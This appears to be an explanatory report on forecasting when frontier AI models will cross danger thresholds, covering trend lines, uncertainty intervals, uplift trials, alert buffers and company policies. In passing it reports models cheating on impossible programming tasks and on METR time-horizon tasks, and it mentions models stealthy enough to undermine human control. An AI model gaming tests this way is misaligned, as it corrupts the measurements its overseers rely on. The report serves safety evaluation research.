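The share of the miss this explains depends on how many problems were impossible to pass. If a fifth were, the May score of 48% on the old set means 60% of the sound problems, and the logit line still doesn't reach 97.6% until spring 2027. If the full 42% were, the May score means 83%, and the line reaches 97.6% in late October 2026, about a month late. The second assumption is extreme, because many errors may have been minor and the 42% also covers the easier tiers. So the corrections probably account for part of the miss, and faster progress for the rest.

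The starting point was also uncertain. A score of 5% on 50 problems means the best model had solved two or three. Starting from two instead of three moves the logit line's projected date by two months.

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but not for tasks it cannot do or does very badly. His example is a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do. The table did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions about a text, so nobody could have projected those skills from it.

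For such tasks, Erdil would reason from what the human brain needs. He assumes that the computing power required to discover learning methods as good as the brain's could fall anywhere in a range of at least 15 powers of ten, and that the total used by 2030 will cover about three more of them. That gives a roughly 20% chance of discovering such methods by then, which he halves because the reasoning may be wrong. This approach avoids drawing a line through scores near zero, but the range is too wide for a developer to use in deciding when to start work on safeguards.

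### Revised trends and expert forecasts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 8 months, then revised that to 4.7 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that newer models then exceeded the revised trend too. For a threshold at eight times the current length, the revision alone cut the projected wait from 24 months to 14.

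The estimates from METR, Epoch AI and AISI all had to be revised toward faster progress. These revisions are not independent evidence for adding a correction to every new projection, because the three organisations tested many of the same models during the same change of pace. If progress slows, all three estimates could be too fast. A developer can at least refit the line after every major release and start preparing by the earliest date that a reasonable fitting period gives.

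Asking experts has not been a dependable alternative to drawing a line. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A developer that had relied on the median expert instead of a line would probably not have been warned earlier.

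## How uncertain a projected crossing date is

A projected date can be wrong because the scores are noisy, because the line has the wrong slope, or because the scoring or the scale misleads. A published confidence interval usually covers only some of these errors. (A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time.)

### Where the errors come from

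Small tests give noisy scores. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the model solved 21 of 45 hard programming problems (47%), below the threshold of 50%. If the 45 problems are a sample of all problems of their kind, the 95% interval runs from 33% to 61%, so the model's true success rate may already be above the threshold. If the threshold refers only to these 45 problems, the remaining noise comes from problems that the model solves in one run and fails in the next. Anthropic's rule reduces that noise by averaging over ten runs, but more runs don't reduce the uncertainty from having so few problems.

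A test also gives less information when its tasks are related. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and Nguyen and Fithian call it "certainly wrong" to treat every result as independent. If all the tasks in a family passed or failed together, the test would have only 79 independent results, and the interval would be about 1.7 times as wide as with 228 independent results. METR allows for this by resampling whole families when it calculates its intervals.

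Models' scores would not lie exactly on a line even if they were measured perfectly. Companies train models of different sizes for different purposes, so some score above the trend and some below. This scatter makes the slope of the line uncertain. An interval around a single model's score doesn't cover the scatter or the error in the slope, but an interval around the trend can cover both.

The scoring rule can change a result without any change in ability. On a virology test that Anthropic uses, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below the 0.80 that the company considers notable, although its predecessor had scored 0.81. The newer model wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earn points, and Anthropic did not regard the drop as a real loss of ability. Mistakes can change a result even more. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* corrects from 5% to 19% the rate at which Claude Opus 4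 cheated on impossible programming tasks after being told not to.

Incomplete elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. When Anthropic tested GPT-5.2-Codex on tasks in a computer terminal, the model solved 57.5% with a standard set of tools and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. On a test of speeding up computer code, Claude Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental set of tools as with the usual one. If elicitation falls short by the same amount for every model, it shifts the line without changing its slope. If elicitation improves over the years, part of the apparent progress comes from better testing.

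To avoid underestimating dangerous abilities, Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model from different points in training and reports the highest score. As with record-setting models, the highest score is partly luck. If five equally good snapshots each have a standard error of 3 points, the best score will be 3.5 points too high on average. Testing more snapshots of each successive model increases this overestimate and makes the line too steep.

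The last source of error is the choice of curve and scale, which can move the projected date by years. Statistical intervals normally leave out this error, along with errors in scoring and elicitation, because the intervals are based on variation in the results, and an error that all the results share causes no variation.

### The prediction interval

A prediction interval gives the range in which the next model's score should fall. For a straight line fitted to n past models, it is

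predicted score ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / S)

Here s is the typical distance of past scores from the line, x is the date of the forecast, and x̄ is the average release date of the past models. S is the sum of the squared distances between each release date and that average. The factor t depends on the number of models and the confidence level. For a 95% interval, t is about 2 with many models, 2.8 with six and 12.7 with three.

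The 1 under the root accounts for the new model's scatter around the line, 1/n for the error in the line's height, and the last term for the error in its slope. The last term grows with distance from the data because a fitted line pivots around the middle of the results, so a small error in slope moves the line very little there but a long way at the far end.

Suppose a developer has released six models, four months apart. Their scores on a capability index rise by 1 point a month, the line stands at 50 on the latest release date, and the typical distance from the line is 3 points. The prediction interval is then:

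- ±10 points on the latest release date
- ±11 points four months later
- ±14 points after a year
- ±19 points after two years

Without the 1, the formula gives a confidence interval for the line instead of a prediction interval for the next model. Enough data can make the confidence interval very narrow, but not the prediction interval, because new models' scores will still scatter around the line. Even Epoch AI's three-month forecast of Astra's score had a 90% interval 8.8 points wide, equivalent to about seven and a half months of progress.

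The formula also assumes that the trend is straight and that the errors of different models are independent. Successive models from one company share data and training methods, so several in a row may lie on the same side of the line. The true interval is then wider than the one the formula gives.

### Why a date is harder to bound than a score

Suppose the developer's threshold is 62, which is 12 points above the line's current value. At 1 point a month, the line reaches the threshold in 12 months. But the 95% interval for the slope runs from 0.5 to 1.5 points a month, and at those two slopes the wait is 24 months and 8 months. The wait is the 12-point gap divided by the slope, so lowering the slope by half a point a month adds 12 months, while raising it by the same amount saves only 4.

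This simple calculation leaves out the error in the line's height. Fieller's method also accounts for this error. For each possible date, the forecaster calculates the confidence interval for the line's height and checks whether it contains the threshold. The dates that pass this check form the interval for the crossing date. The table shows the result for three amounts of scatter, each with a best estimate of 12 months.

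| Typical distance of scores from the line | 95% interval for the slope, points a month | 95% interval for the crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.5 to 1.5 | 4 to 34 months |
| 5 points | 0.2 to 1.8 | 1 month to 10 years |
| 6.5 points | −0.1 to 2.1 | from now on, with no upper end |

In the last row, the results are too noisy to show that scores are rising at all. A flat line never reaches the threshold, so no date is late enough to be a safe upper limit. (The method then also accepts some dates in the distant past, when a falling line would have crossed the threshold on its way down.)

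Forecasters often avoid this by simulating thousands of possible lines and discarding those that never cross. That gives a finite range, but only by assuming that scores are rising. The assumption may be reasonable for AI capabilities, since there is plenty of other evidence of progress. But the forecaster should state it, because the upper end of the range depends on it more than on the data.

A range of projected dates with no upper end is a bigger problem for safety scores than for dangerous capabilities. A developer preparing for a dangerous capability mainly needs the earliest plausible date, which is still finite, but one waiting for models to become safe enough needs the latest.

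For a danger threshold, the developer should also allow for a single model that scores above the trend. In the first row of the table, the trend line is unlikely to cross the threshold within four months, but individual models scatter around the line, so one could plausibly reach the threshold after little more than one month.

### How long until a horizon of one working month?

METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If horizons double every four months, growing from 16 hours to a working month (167 hours) would take about 13.5 months. It would take about 17 months from the low end of METR's interval and 6 months from the high end.

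The doubling time is uncertain too, and METR's own estimates have ranged from about three to seven months depending on the fitting period.

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 hours | 5 months | 6 months | 11 months |
| 16 hours | 10 months | 13.5 months | 24 months |
| 8.5 hours | 13 months | 17 months | 30 months |

The errors in the starting horizon and the doubling time are related, because the latest model helps to determine the slope. If its measured horizon is too long, the line also becomes too steep. The extremes of 5 and 30 months, which require both errors to shift the crossing date in the same direction, are therefore more likely than they would be if the errors were independent.

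A line through only two models shows how strong this effect can be. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, and Anthropic released it a little over four months before Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview's horizon is 8.5 hours, horizons doubled every six and a half months, and a horizon of one working month is 28 months away. If it is 55 hours, horizons doubled every five or six weeks, and a horizon of one working month is two months away. The latest model shifts a line through many models much less.

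METR's horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how it scores the attempts in which the model cheated. The horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes.

If horizons double every four months, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours is 15.5 months from the threshold, one with a horizon of 71 hours is 5 months away, and one with a horizon of more than 270 hours has already crossed it. The choice of scoring rule therefore changes the projected date more than the whole interval for Mythos Preview does, and testing GPT-5.6 Sol more often would not settle which rule to use.

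If a model exploits a flaw in the test, counting the attempt as a success overstates its ability to do the work, but counting it as a failure may understate that ability, because the model might have solved the task without cheating. A developer that bases its threshold on time horizons should decide how to count these attempts before it sees the results.

### An uplift trial close to its threshold

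Anthropic's trials of how much Claude helps with virology show that a projection means little when the results are noisy. Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus. Some could use Claude, while a control group had only the internet. The uplift is the average score with Claude divided by the average score without it. Anthropic registered in advance that an uplift above 2× would be an important signal, as would an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 with Claude's help.

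| Model | Released | Average score with the model | Uplift | Critical failures | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 0.40 | 1.32× | 9.6 | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0.50 | 1.82× | 8.4 | 2 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.67, later 0.61 | 1.97× | 5.8, later 5.6 | 4 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.52 | – | 6.6 | 3 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | – | 4.3 | 3 days |

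From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the uplift rose by 0.15 in six months. At that rate, the remaining 0.03 would take about five weeks, so a straight line reaches 2× at the end of 2025. But Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful to participants than Opus 4.5.

This reversal is not surprising, given how few people took part. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, ten people used Opus 4.5 and eleven were in its control group, while ten used Opus 4.6 and six were in its control group.

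An earlier trial shows how uncertain a measured uplift can be. In May 2025, Anthropic had groups of eight to ten people draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group scored 25% ± 13%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, an uplift of 2.53×. Uplift is one uncertain number divided by another, so Fieller's method applies here too. If the ±13 points are 95% intervals, the true uplift could be anywhere from 1.6× to 5.4×. That range includes both of Anthropic's thresholds for the trial, 2.8× for acceptable risk and 5× for significant additional risk. If the ±13 points are standard deviations of individual scores, the range is narrower but still runs from about 1.8× to 4×.

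Suppose individual scores in the virology trial also had a standard deviation of 13 points. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's uplift would then be about 1.5× to 2.6×. Anthropic would need roughly 300 people in each of the four groups to tell 1.97× from 1.82× with any confidence.

Participants also had more time in the later trial, with four days for Opus 4.5 compared with two for Opus 4. Anthropic compared each group with a control group that had the same amount of time, but this removes the effect of the extra time only if it raises both groups' scores by the same proportion.

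The first system card to report the Opus 4.5 trial gave an average score of 0.668, but the next gave 0.61. If the control group's score stayed the same, the lower figure means an uplift of 1.80×, slightly below Opus 4's, and the rise that the projection extended would disappear.

The projection is still unreliable with Sonnet 3.7 added. A line fitted to the three original uplift figures rises by 0.065 a month and reaches 2× in November 2025, just before Opus 4.5 scored 1.97×. But with only three results, the 95% interval for the slope runs from −0.38 to 0.51 a month, which includes zero, so the crossing date has no upper limit. Anthropic could have added a fourth result in August 2025, but it ran no human trials for Claude Opus 4.1.

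The dip in February 2026 is equally weak evidence that progress had stopped. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's other biology tests, and its participants had one less day to work.

A straight line from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 reaches the old threshold of 4.5 critical failures in late February 2026. Opus 4.6 did not reach it, and Mythos Preview crossed it in April with 4.3, about six weeks later than projected. With groups this small, the projection may have been that close partly by luck. By then Anthropic had tightened the threshold to 1.8 failures after consulting experts. The same line reaches 1.8 in September 2026, more than six months after it reaches 4.5, so on this measure the new threshold moved the projected date by more than the projection's error.

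### How to report a projection

A forecaster should report a range of dates and say which errors it covers. The forecaster should also name the score, the scoring rule, the models in the fit and the date of the latest result. For errors the range doesn't cover, the forecaster should do separate calculations, changing one assumption at a time.

Such a report could compare several curves and scales for a time horizon of one working month. The table starts from Mythos Preview's horizon of 16 hours and uses an assumed recent doubling time of four months.

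| How progress continues | Months from 16 hours | Months from 55 and from 8.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 12 | 6 and 15 |
| Doubling every four months | 13.5 | 6 and 17 |
| S-shaped curve that levels off at 200 hours | 23 | 15 and 27 |
| Straight line in hours, at the pace of the last four months | 76 | 16 and 149 |
| S-shaped curve that levels off at 160 hours | never | never |

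These rows are not equally likely, and averaging their dates would be meaningless. The straight line in hours, for example, fits METR's past results badly. A forecaster should say which rows are plausible and why, and leave out any that the data clearly contradict. The curve that levels off at 160 hours is harder to exclude, because S-shaped curves look exponential at first.

A developer deciding when to start building safeguards also needs to know the chance that a model crosses the threshold before they are ready. In the example with six past models, the best estimate of the crossing date was 12 months away. If the safeguards take six months to build and work starts now, a new model released on the day they are finished has about a 12% chance of being above the threshold. A developer that finds this chance too high should start now, even though the best estimate suggests it could wait another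 six months.

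## Placing the threshold and a warning line on the scale

The crossing dates calculated so far assume the threshold is a known number, such as 62 points or 167 hours, but developers write most thresholds in words. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without a measurable condition.

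Companies also struggle to apply such wording. Anthropic has a threshold for models that "significantly help" expert-backed teams make chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than any past catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, conceded that many models already do this if the threshold is read literally. The company considered that reading too literal, judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording. Whether the crossing date is in the past or the future therefore depends on which reading is used.

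### From a described harm to a pass mark

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe how developers get from a feared harm to a test result that triggers action. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. For future models, the steps are:

1. Describe how a model could cause the harm.
2. Identify a precursor, an ability that a model would show before it could cause that harm.
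3. Design a proxy task, a safe task that requires the precursor.
4. Try to get current models to do the proxy task.
5. If a model succeeds, stop development or release until precautions are in place.

Every step except testing, which produces the score, requires human judgement. Anterola and colleagues made several such judgements in proposing a common cyber threshold. They started from descriptions such as that of OpenAI's High level, which includes automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". As a proxy task, they chose a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, because current models had not saturated it and it tests an attack from start to finish. They rejected Cybench, on which the best models already solve about 93% of the exercises.

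| Model | Released | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Runs that completed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

A low score on a proxy task is reassuring only if a model that fails it can't do the dangerous task either. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this condition fails if there is another route to the harm. In the simulated network, every attack starts from the same entry point, so the test doesn't measure how well a model could trick an employee into revealing a password.

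Testing the dangerous task directly would often be unethical. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that researchers check how well a proxy task predicts performance on other, similar tasks before they rely on it for a dangerous one. It suggests that the proxy should explain at least a quarter of the variation in performance. This is a modest requirement, since it leaves up to three quarters unexplained. The dangerous task may also differ more from the proxy than the tasks used in the check.

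The effort that goes into testing also affects where the pass mark should be. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a test of exploiting a common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded on 5% of the flaws. With better software around it, the same model succeeded on 71% in one attempt and on all of them in several. With a pass mark of 50%, the model would have failed the first test and passed the second. On the simulated network, models also do better when they are allowed to read and write more text, and the gains had not levelled off at the largest text budget tested. Anterola and colleagues therefore fix the budget as part of their threshold.

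Evaluators also have to decide what to count. The two Claude Opus models' averages rose by 5 steps in about ten weeks, and a straight line at that pace reaches all 32 steps in late September 2026. But Anterola and colleagues set the pass mark at any completed attack, and two models did that in April while averaging only 22 steps. Counting completed attacks instead would not have helped a forecaster in February, because both earlier models had scored zero.

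Finally, the rule has to allow for chance. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the confidence interval for a model's completion rate to be above zero, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. With the exact interval they use, however, a single completed run is enough to put the lower end above zero (at 0.25% for one completion in ten runs). Requiring a lower end above 5% would take three completions in ten runs, but someone would then have to justify the 5%, which Anterola and colleagues wanted to avoid.

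For a danger threshold, the upper end of the interval arguably matters more. A model that fails all ten runs could still have a true completion rate of up to 31%. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm, and they want human uplift trials to be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest concerning effect.

A pass mark can be useful even if it is somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated network, but its results triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy because Anthropic had dropped its unfinished cyber threshold two months earlier. A common pass mark would have applied to both models.

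### Does anybody know which height matters?

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a more basic objection. Even if a line is predictable, people mostly want to know what happens in the world when it reaches a certain height. For example, forecasters can extend a line of perplexity scores, which measure how badly a language model predicts text, but they have to run a model with a given perplexity to find out how well it plays chess. Similarly, nobody knows at what height an AI could kill everyone, and at that height it would be too late to find out by running the model.

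The objection is convincing for general measures such as perplexity or ECI, but weaker when the test resembles the dangerous activity. A model that breaks through a simulated company network has shown much of the ability that worries people, though the test doesn't show how much damage the model could do outside it.

A developer can also commit to a pass mark without knowing exactly where the danger begins. It is clear when a driver has broken a speed limit of 50 km/h, even though driving doesn't suddenly become deadly at that speed. An agreed pass mark likewise settles when a developer must act, and a forecaster can project when results will reach it. But agreeing on a pass mark doesn't show that it is low enough, and for the worst harms nobody can check that from experience.

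Models of expected harm are an attempt to work out how low it should be. Anterola and colleagues calculate, for each type of attack:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They do this with and without AI, and add up the differences. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that the yearly harm would rise by $67.9 billion if anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They compare this with $1 billion, the damage from a single incident that California's SB-53 treats as catastrophic. To keep the extra harm below $1 billion, access restrictions would have to cut criminals' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of what it would be with open access.

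Anterola and colleagues chose many of these inputs themselves and left out AI's benefits for defenders. About three quarters of the extra harm comes from simple crimes such as phishing, where they think defensive AI is most advanced. But even if defenders offset all the extra harm from simple crimes, $18.25 billion would remain. So in this model, open access to Mythos Preview would cause more than $1 billion of harm a year under a wide range of assumptions.

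The score at which the harm first reaches $1 billion is much harder to estimate. If the harm is proportional to the share of runs in which a model completes the simulated attack, and Mythos Preview's 60% corresponds to $18.25 billion, then the harm reaches $1 billion at a completion rate of about 3.3%. That rate would be 16% if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, and 1.6% if cybercrime costs $1 trillion. Tests with ten runs can't measure such low rates well. A model with a true rate of 3.3% would fail all ten runs about 70% of the time, and showing with 95% confidence that a model is below that rate would take about 90 runs with no completions.

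The calculation therefore narrows an unknown value to a range whose highest value is ten times its lowest, but only for one kind of harm and only if its other assumptions hold. It doesn't provide such a range for biological weapons, because there are too few past attacks to check any of its three factors against.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past human trials to fit a formula that predicts uplift from a model's scores on several cheap benchmarks, then running new trials mainly when the predicted uplift exceeds a threshold. This would give a forecaster many more results to draw a line through. But there are still too few trials to fit such a formula reliably. Anthropic's virology trials provide three uplift figures, and a formula using three benchmarks could fit any three figures perfectly.

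Barnett and Thiergart propose putting the burden of proof on developers, who would have to publish the assumptions that connect their tests to safety and justify them to outside experts. If the justification were inadequate, development would stop. They think many of these assumptions can't be justified today, especially for AI systems that act on their own, so applying the proposal strictly would stop development now.

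### Relative and absolute thresholds

A threshold can limit how much AI raises the chance of a harm, or how high that chance gets. These two kinds of threshold can give opposite answers when an attack has several stages that must all succeed.

Suppose an attack has six stages. Without AI, an attacker has a 0.3 chance of passing each of two stages and a 0.1 chance of passing each of the other four. AI raises the 0.3 chances to 0.9 but doesn't change the others.

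- Without AI: 0.3² × 0.1⁴ = 0.000009, or about 1 in 111,000
- With AI: 0.9² × 0.1⁴ = 0.000081, or about 1 in 12,300

The attack is nine times as likely to succeed, which is far above a threshold of 2× uplift. But its chance of success is still below 1 in 10,000, far short of a threshold of 1 in 1,000. Further progress on the same two stages would barely narrow this gap, because even certain success at both would only raise the chance to 1 in 10,000.

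Projecting overall success from the first ninefold rise would therefore give a badly wrong forecast. Overall success should level off as the two easier stages approach certainty, then rise steeply if AI starts to help with a harder one. Raising the chance of success at one hard stage from 0.1 to 0.9 would multiply the overall chance by nine again.

Anterola and colleagues model a biological attack as a chain of six stages. They warn that multiplying the stages' probabilities can understate the risk, because at some stages an attacker who fails by one route can try another. If two of the hard stages each have three independent routes, and each route has a 0.1 chance of success, the chance of passing each stage is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27.

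The result also depends on whether the same people tend to succeed at every stage. If one team in ten can pass all four hard stages and the other nine can pass none, testing each stage separately gives a 0.1 chance of passing each one. Multiplying those four chances gives 0.0001, but the actual chance that a team passes all four is 0.1. To avoid this error, Anterola and colleagues define the chance at each stage as the chance for attackers who have passed all the earlier ones.

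| Assumption about the four hard stages | Overall chance without AI | Overall chance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| One route each, all independent | 1 in 111,000 | 1 in 12,300 |
| Three routes at two of the stages | 1 in 15,100 | 1 in 1,680 |
| One team in ten can pass all four | 1 in 111 | 1 in 12 |

The overall chance rises ninefold in every row, because the stages that AI doesn't affect cancel out when the chance with AI is divided by the chance without it. This makes a relative threshold easier to use, because evaluators can measure uplift without knowing how hard those stages are. An absolute threshold is closer to what people care about, but evaluators need to know the chance at every stage to compare a model with it.

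Anterola and colleagues sketch a compromise threshold for biological risk. It would require an uplift of, for example, 2×, coming mainly from the stages that currently hold attackers back. In the six-stage example, AI would not cross this threshold because it helps only with the easier stages. They can't apply the threshold yet because nobody has produced the estimates it needs for each stage.

A relative threshold also depends on the comparison group. OpenAI's High level for biology compares people who have a model's help with people who have the tools of 2021. If a developer instead compared its new model with last year's models, each generation could show a small uplift while the total uplift kept growing. If people without AI never succeed, the uplift is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a warning that AI has made a new group of people dangerous.

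### Safety buffers and alert thresholds

Since nobody can place a danger threshold exactly, developers can set a warning line some distance below it. Barnett and Thiergart report that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework both discussed this safety buffer explicitly, while later versions of Anthropic's policy relied on one implicitly. Google DeepMind has kept the idea in its alert thresholds, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls these levels an improvement, but criticises the framework for still relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

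A buffer works if models reach the alert threshold before they gain the dangerous ability, and a test shows this while there is still time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways it can fail. The gap may be so small that a model crosses it between two tests, or the precursor and the dangerous ability may appear together, for example because the same improvement in training causes both. More frequent testing helps only with the first problem.

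How much warning a buffer gives depends on the pace of progress. If a developer sets its alert threshold six ECI points below the danger threshold, models improving at the recent pace of 14 points a year would cross that gap in about five months. At twice that pace, they would cross it in about two and a half months.

Some of that time passes before anyone sees a result. If the developer tests every three months, a model may reach the alert threshold just after a test.

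| Pace of progress | Time to cross six points | Shortest notice with a test every three months | Buffer that guarantees six months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 5 months | 2 months | 10.5 points |
| 28 points a year | 2.5 months | none | 21 points |

The last column is the pace multiplied by nine months, three for the gap between tests and six for preparation. Real progress is less steady. On Anthropic's internal index, Mythos Preview scored 9 points higher than a model released two months earlier, so a single release could cross a six-point buffer.

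When progress speeds up, a developer has to lower its alert threshold to get the same amount of notice. With a danger threshold of 180, the alert threshold in this example would move from 169.5 to 159. A model with a score of 167, such as OpenAI's Astra, would then be past the alert threshold even though the model hadn't changed, and the six months of preparation should already have started. The developer could avoid this by setting the alert threshold for the faster pace from the start, but it would then get more false alarms.

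A lower danger threshold can also serve as a warning for a higher one. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in about seven months, so anyone who used High as an alert threshold for Critical had that much notice.

### How late testers notice a crossing

The example with quarterly tests assumes that a test always shows when a model has passed a threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, drop that assumption and calculate how late testers would notice the crossing. They place danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and assume it rises one level per time step. Their tests can miss a model's abilities but never falsely detect one. The testers' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has shown, so any error is an underestimate.

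If the tests cover the scale evenly, the chance that testers have not yet noticed a crossing is

chance of having missed it = e^(−k × d)

Here d is how far the model has gone beyond the threshold, and k measures how sensitive the tests are. Bova and colleagues compare strong tests with tests a quarter as sensitive. Their results fit k values of about 2 and 0.5.

| How the tests cover the scale | Average delay, strong tests | Average delay, weak tests | Never noticed, strong tests | Never noticed, weak tests |
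|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly, threshold at level 5 | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps | almost 0% | just under 10% |
| Few tests above level 6, threshold at level 5 | just under 0.5 steps | 1.27 steps | about 10% | about 40% |
| Few tests above level 6, threshold moved above it | about 1 step | about 1 step | over 80% | over 80% |

The average delays include only the crossings that testers notice. When there are few tests above level 6, most of the crossings that weak tests would have caught late are missed entirely, so the average delay for weak tests falls from 1.5 to 1.27 steps even though testing has become worse. A developer that relied on the average delay would think its testing had improved.

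Concentrating all the tests well above the threshold doesn't work either. Testers usually still find out that models have crossed the threshold, but about one time step later, and until then they have little idea how dangerous models have become. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the effort between tests near the present level of danger and tests of more severe dangers.

The same formula shows how much an alert threshold depends on good tests. If the alert threshold is one level below the danger threshold, then when the model reaches the danger threshold, there is a 61% chance that weak tests still haven't detected it crossing the alert threshold, compared with 14% for strong tests.

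Bova and colleagues chose their numbers only for illustration, and a time step doesn't correspond to any number of months. They also rule out false alarms, which makes the testers' position look simpler than it is. With real tests, a developer has to decide whether a surprising result is a mistake, and they warn that a developer facing a tight deadline may be tempted to dismiss a correct warning.

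*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) later used METR's data to simulate what happens when testers can't afford enough difficult tasks. In the simulation, time horizons double about every seven months, and testers evaluate a new model every three months from 2025 to 2030. The threshold is a time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 291 hours. A full test has tasks ranging from those the model solves 90% of the time to those it solves 10% of the time. If testers have less money, they drop the hardest tasks first. In METR's data, the cost of running a task roughly doubles when its length doubles, so halving the budget removes only about the last doubling of task length.

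Bova compared METR's logistic curve with a weighted score, which adds up success rates and gives harder tasks more weight. A developer might use a similar score when it sets a threshold as a share of tasks solved. With a nearly full budget, both methods detected the crossing on time. With smaller budgets, the logistic curve still did, but the weighted score detected it late or not at all. This is because tasks missing from the test add nothing to the weighted score, even if the model could have solved them, whereas the curve estimates the model's ability on long tasks from its results on shorter ones.

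This is a good argument for recording how difficult each task is. But the simulation favours the logistic curve, because Bova generated the models' results from one and gave all the models the same slope, although the slopes in METR's data vary considerably. The simulation therefore leaves out the possibility, raised earlier, that month-long tasks are easier or harder than the curve implies.

### The forecast that the EU asks for

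In the European Union, developers can commit to forecasting when they will cross their own thresholds. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU AI Act. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing their risks.

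In that framework, developers divide risks into tiers defined mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. The developers then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution instead of a single date, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

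The requirement for measurable tiers addresses the problem that Stelling and colleagues found in company policies, because a developer can't forecast when a model will become "severe" without first deciding what to measure. But each developer still defines its own tiers and chooses its own forecasting method. If one developer expects to reach its next tier in 2027 and another in 2029, the difference may come from where they placed their tiers rather than how fast their models are improving.

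## Thresholds defined as a rate of progress

The thresholds discussed so far are levels on a scale, such as a time horizon of 167 hours. For one danger, AI companies have instead set a threshold on the rate of progress. They worry that AI systems will speed up AI research, and that the better systems this produces will speed it up further. Faster progress also means that AI systems reach every other threshold sooner.

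### What the companies count as acceleration

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, gives two ways to cross the threshold. Either the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress accelerates dramatically. Dramatic acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the usual rate, and that automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase. The rate must be double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three model generations.

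OpenAI's threshold is part of its Critical level for AI self-improvement. A model reaches that level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a generation's worth of improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustainably for several months. OpenAI's example is making the improvement from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. This wording dates from April 2025 and may change in OpenAI's rewrite of the framework.

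Google DeepMind doesn't put a number on its threshold. Under its September 2025 framework, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, a model crosses the threshold if the company has used it to speed up AI development and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In April 2026, the company added a lower level for models that are stealthy enough, and aware enough of their situation, that it can't rule out them undermining human control. At both levels, it requires safeguards on high-risk internal uses as well as on releases, because a model that does AI research can be dangerous before it is released.

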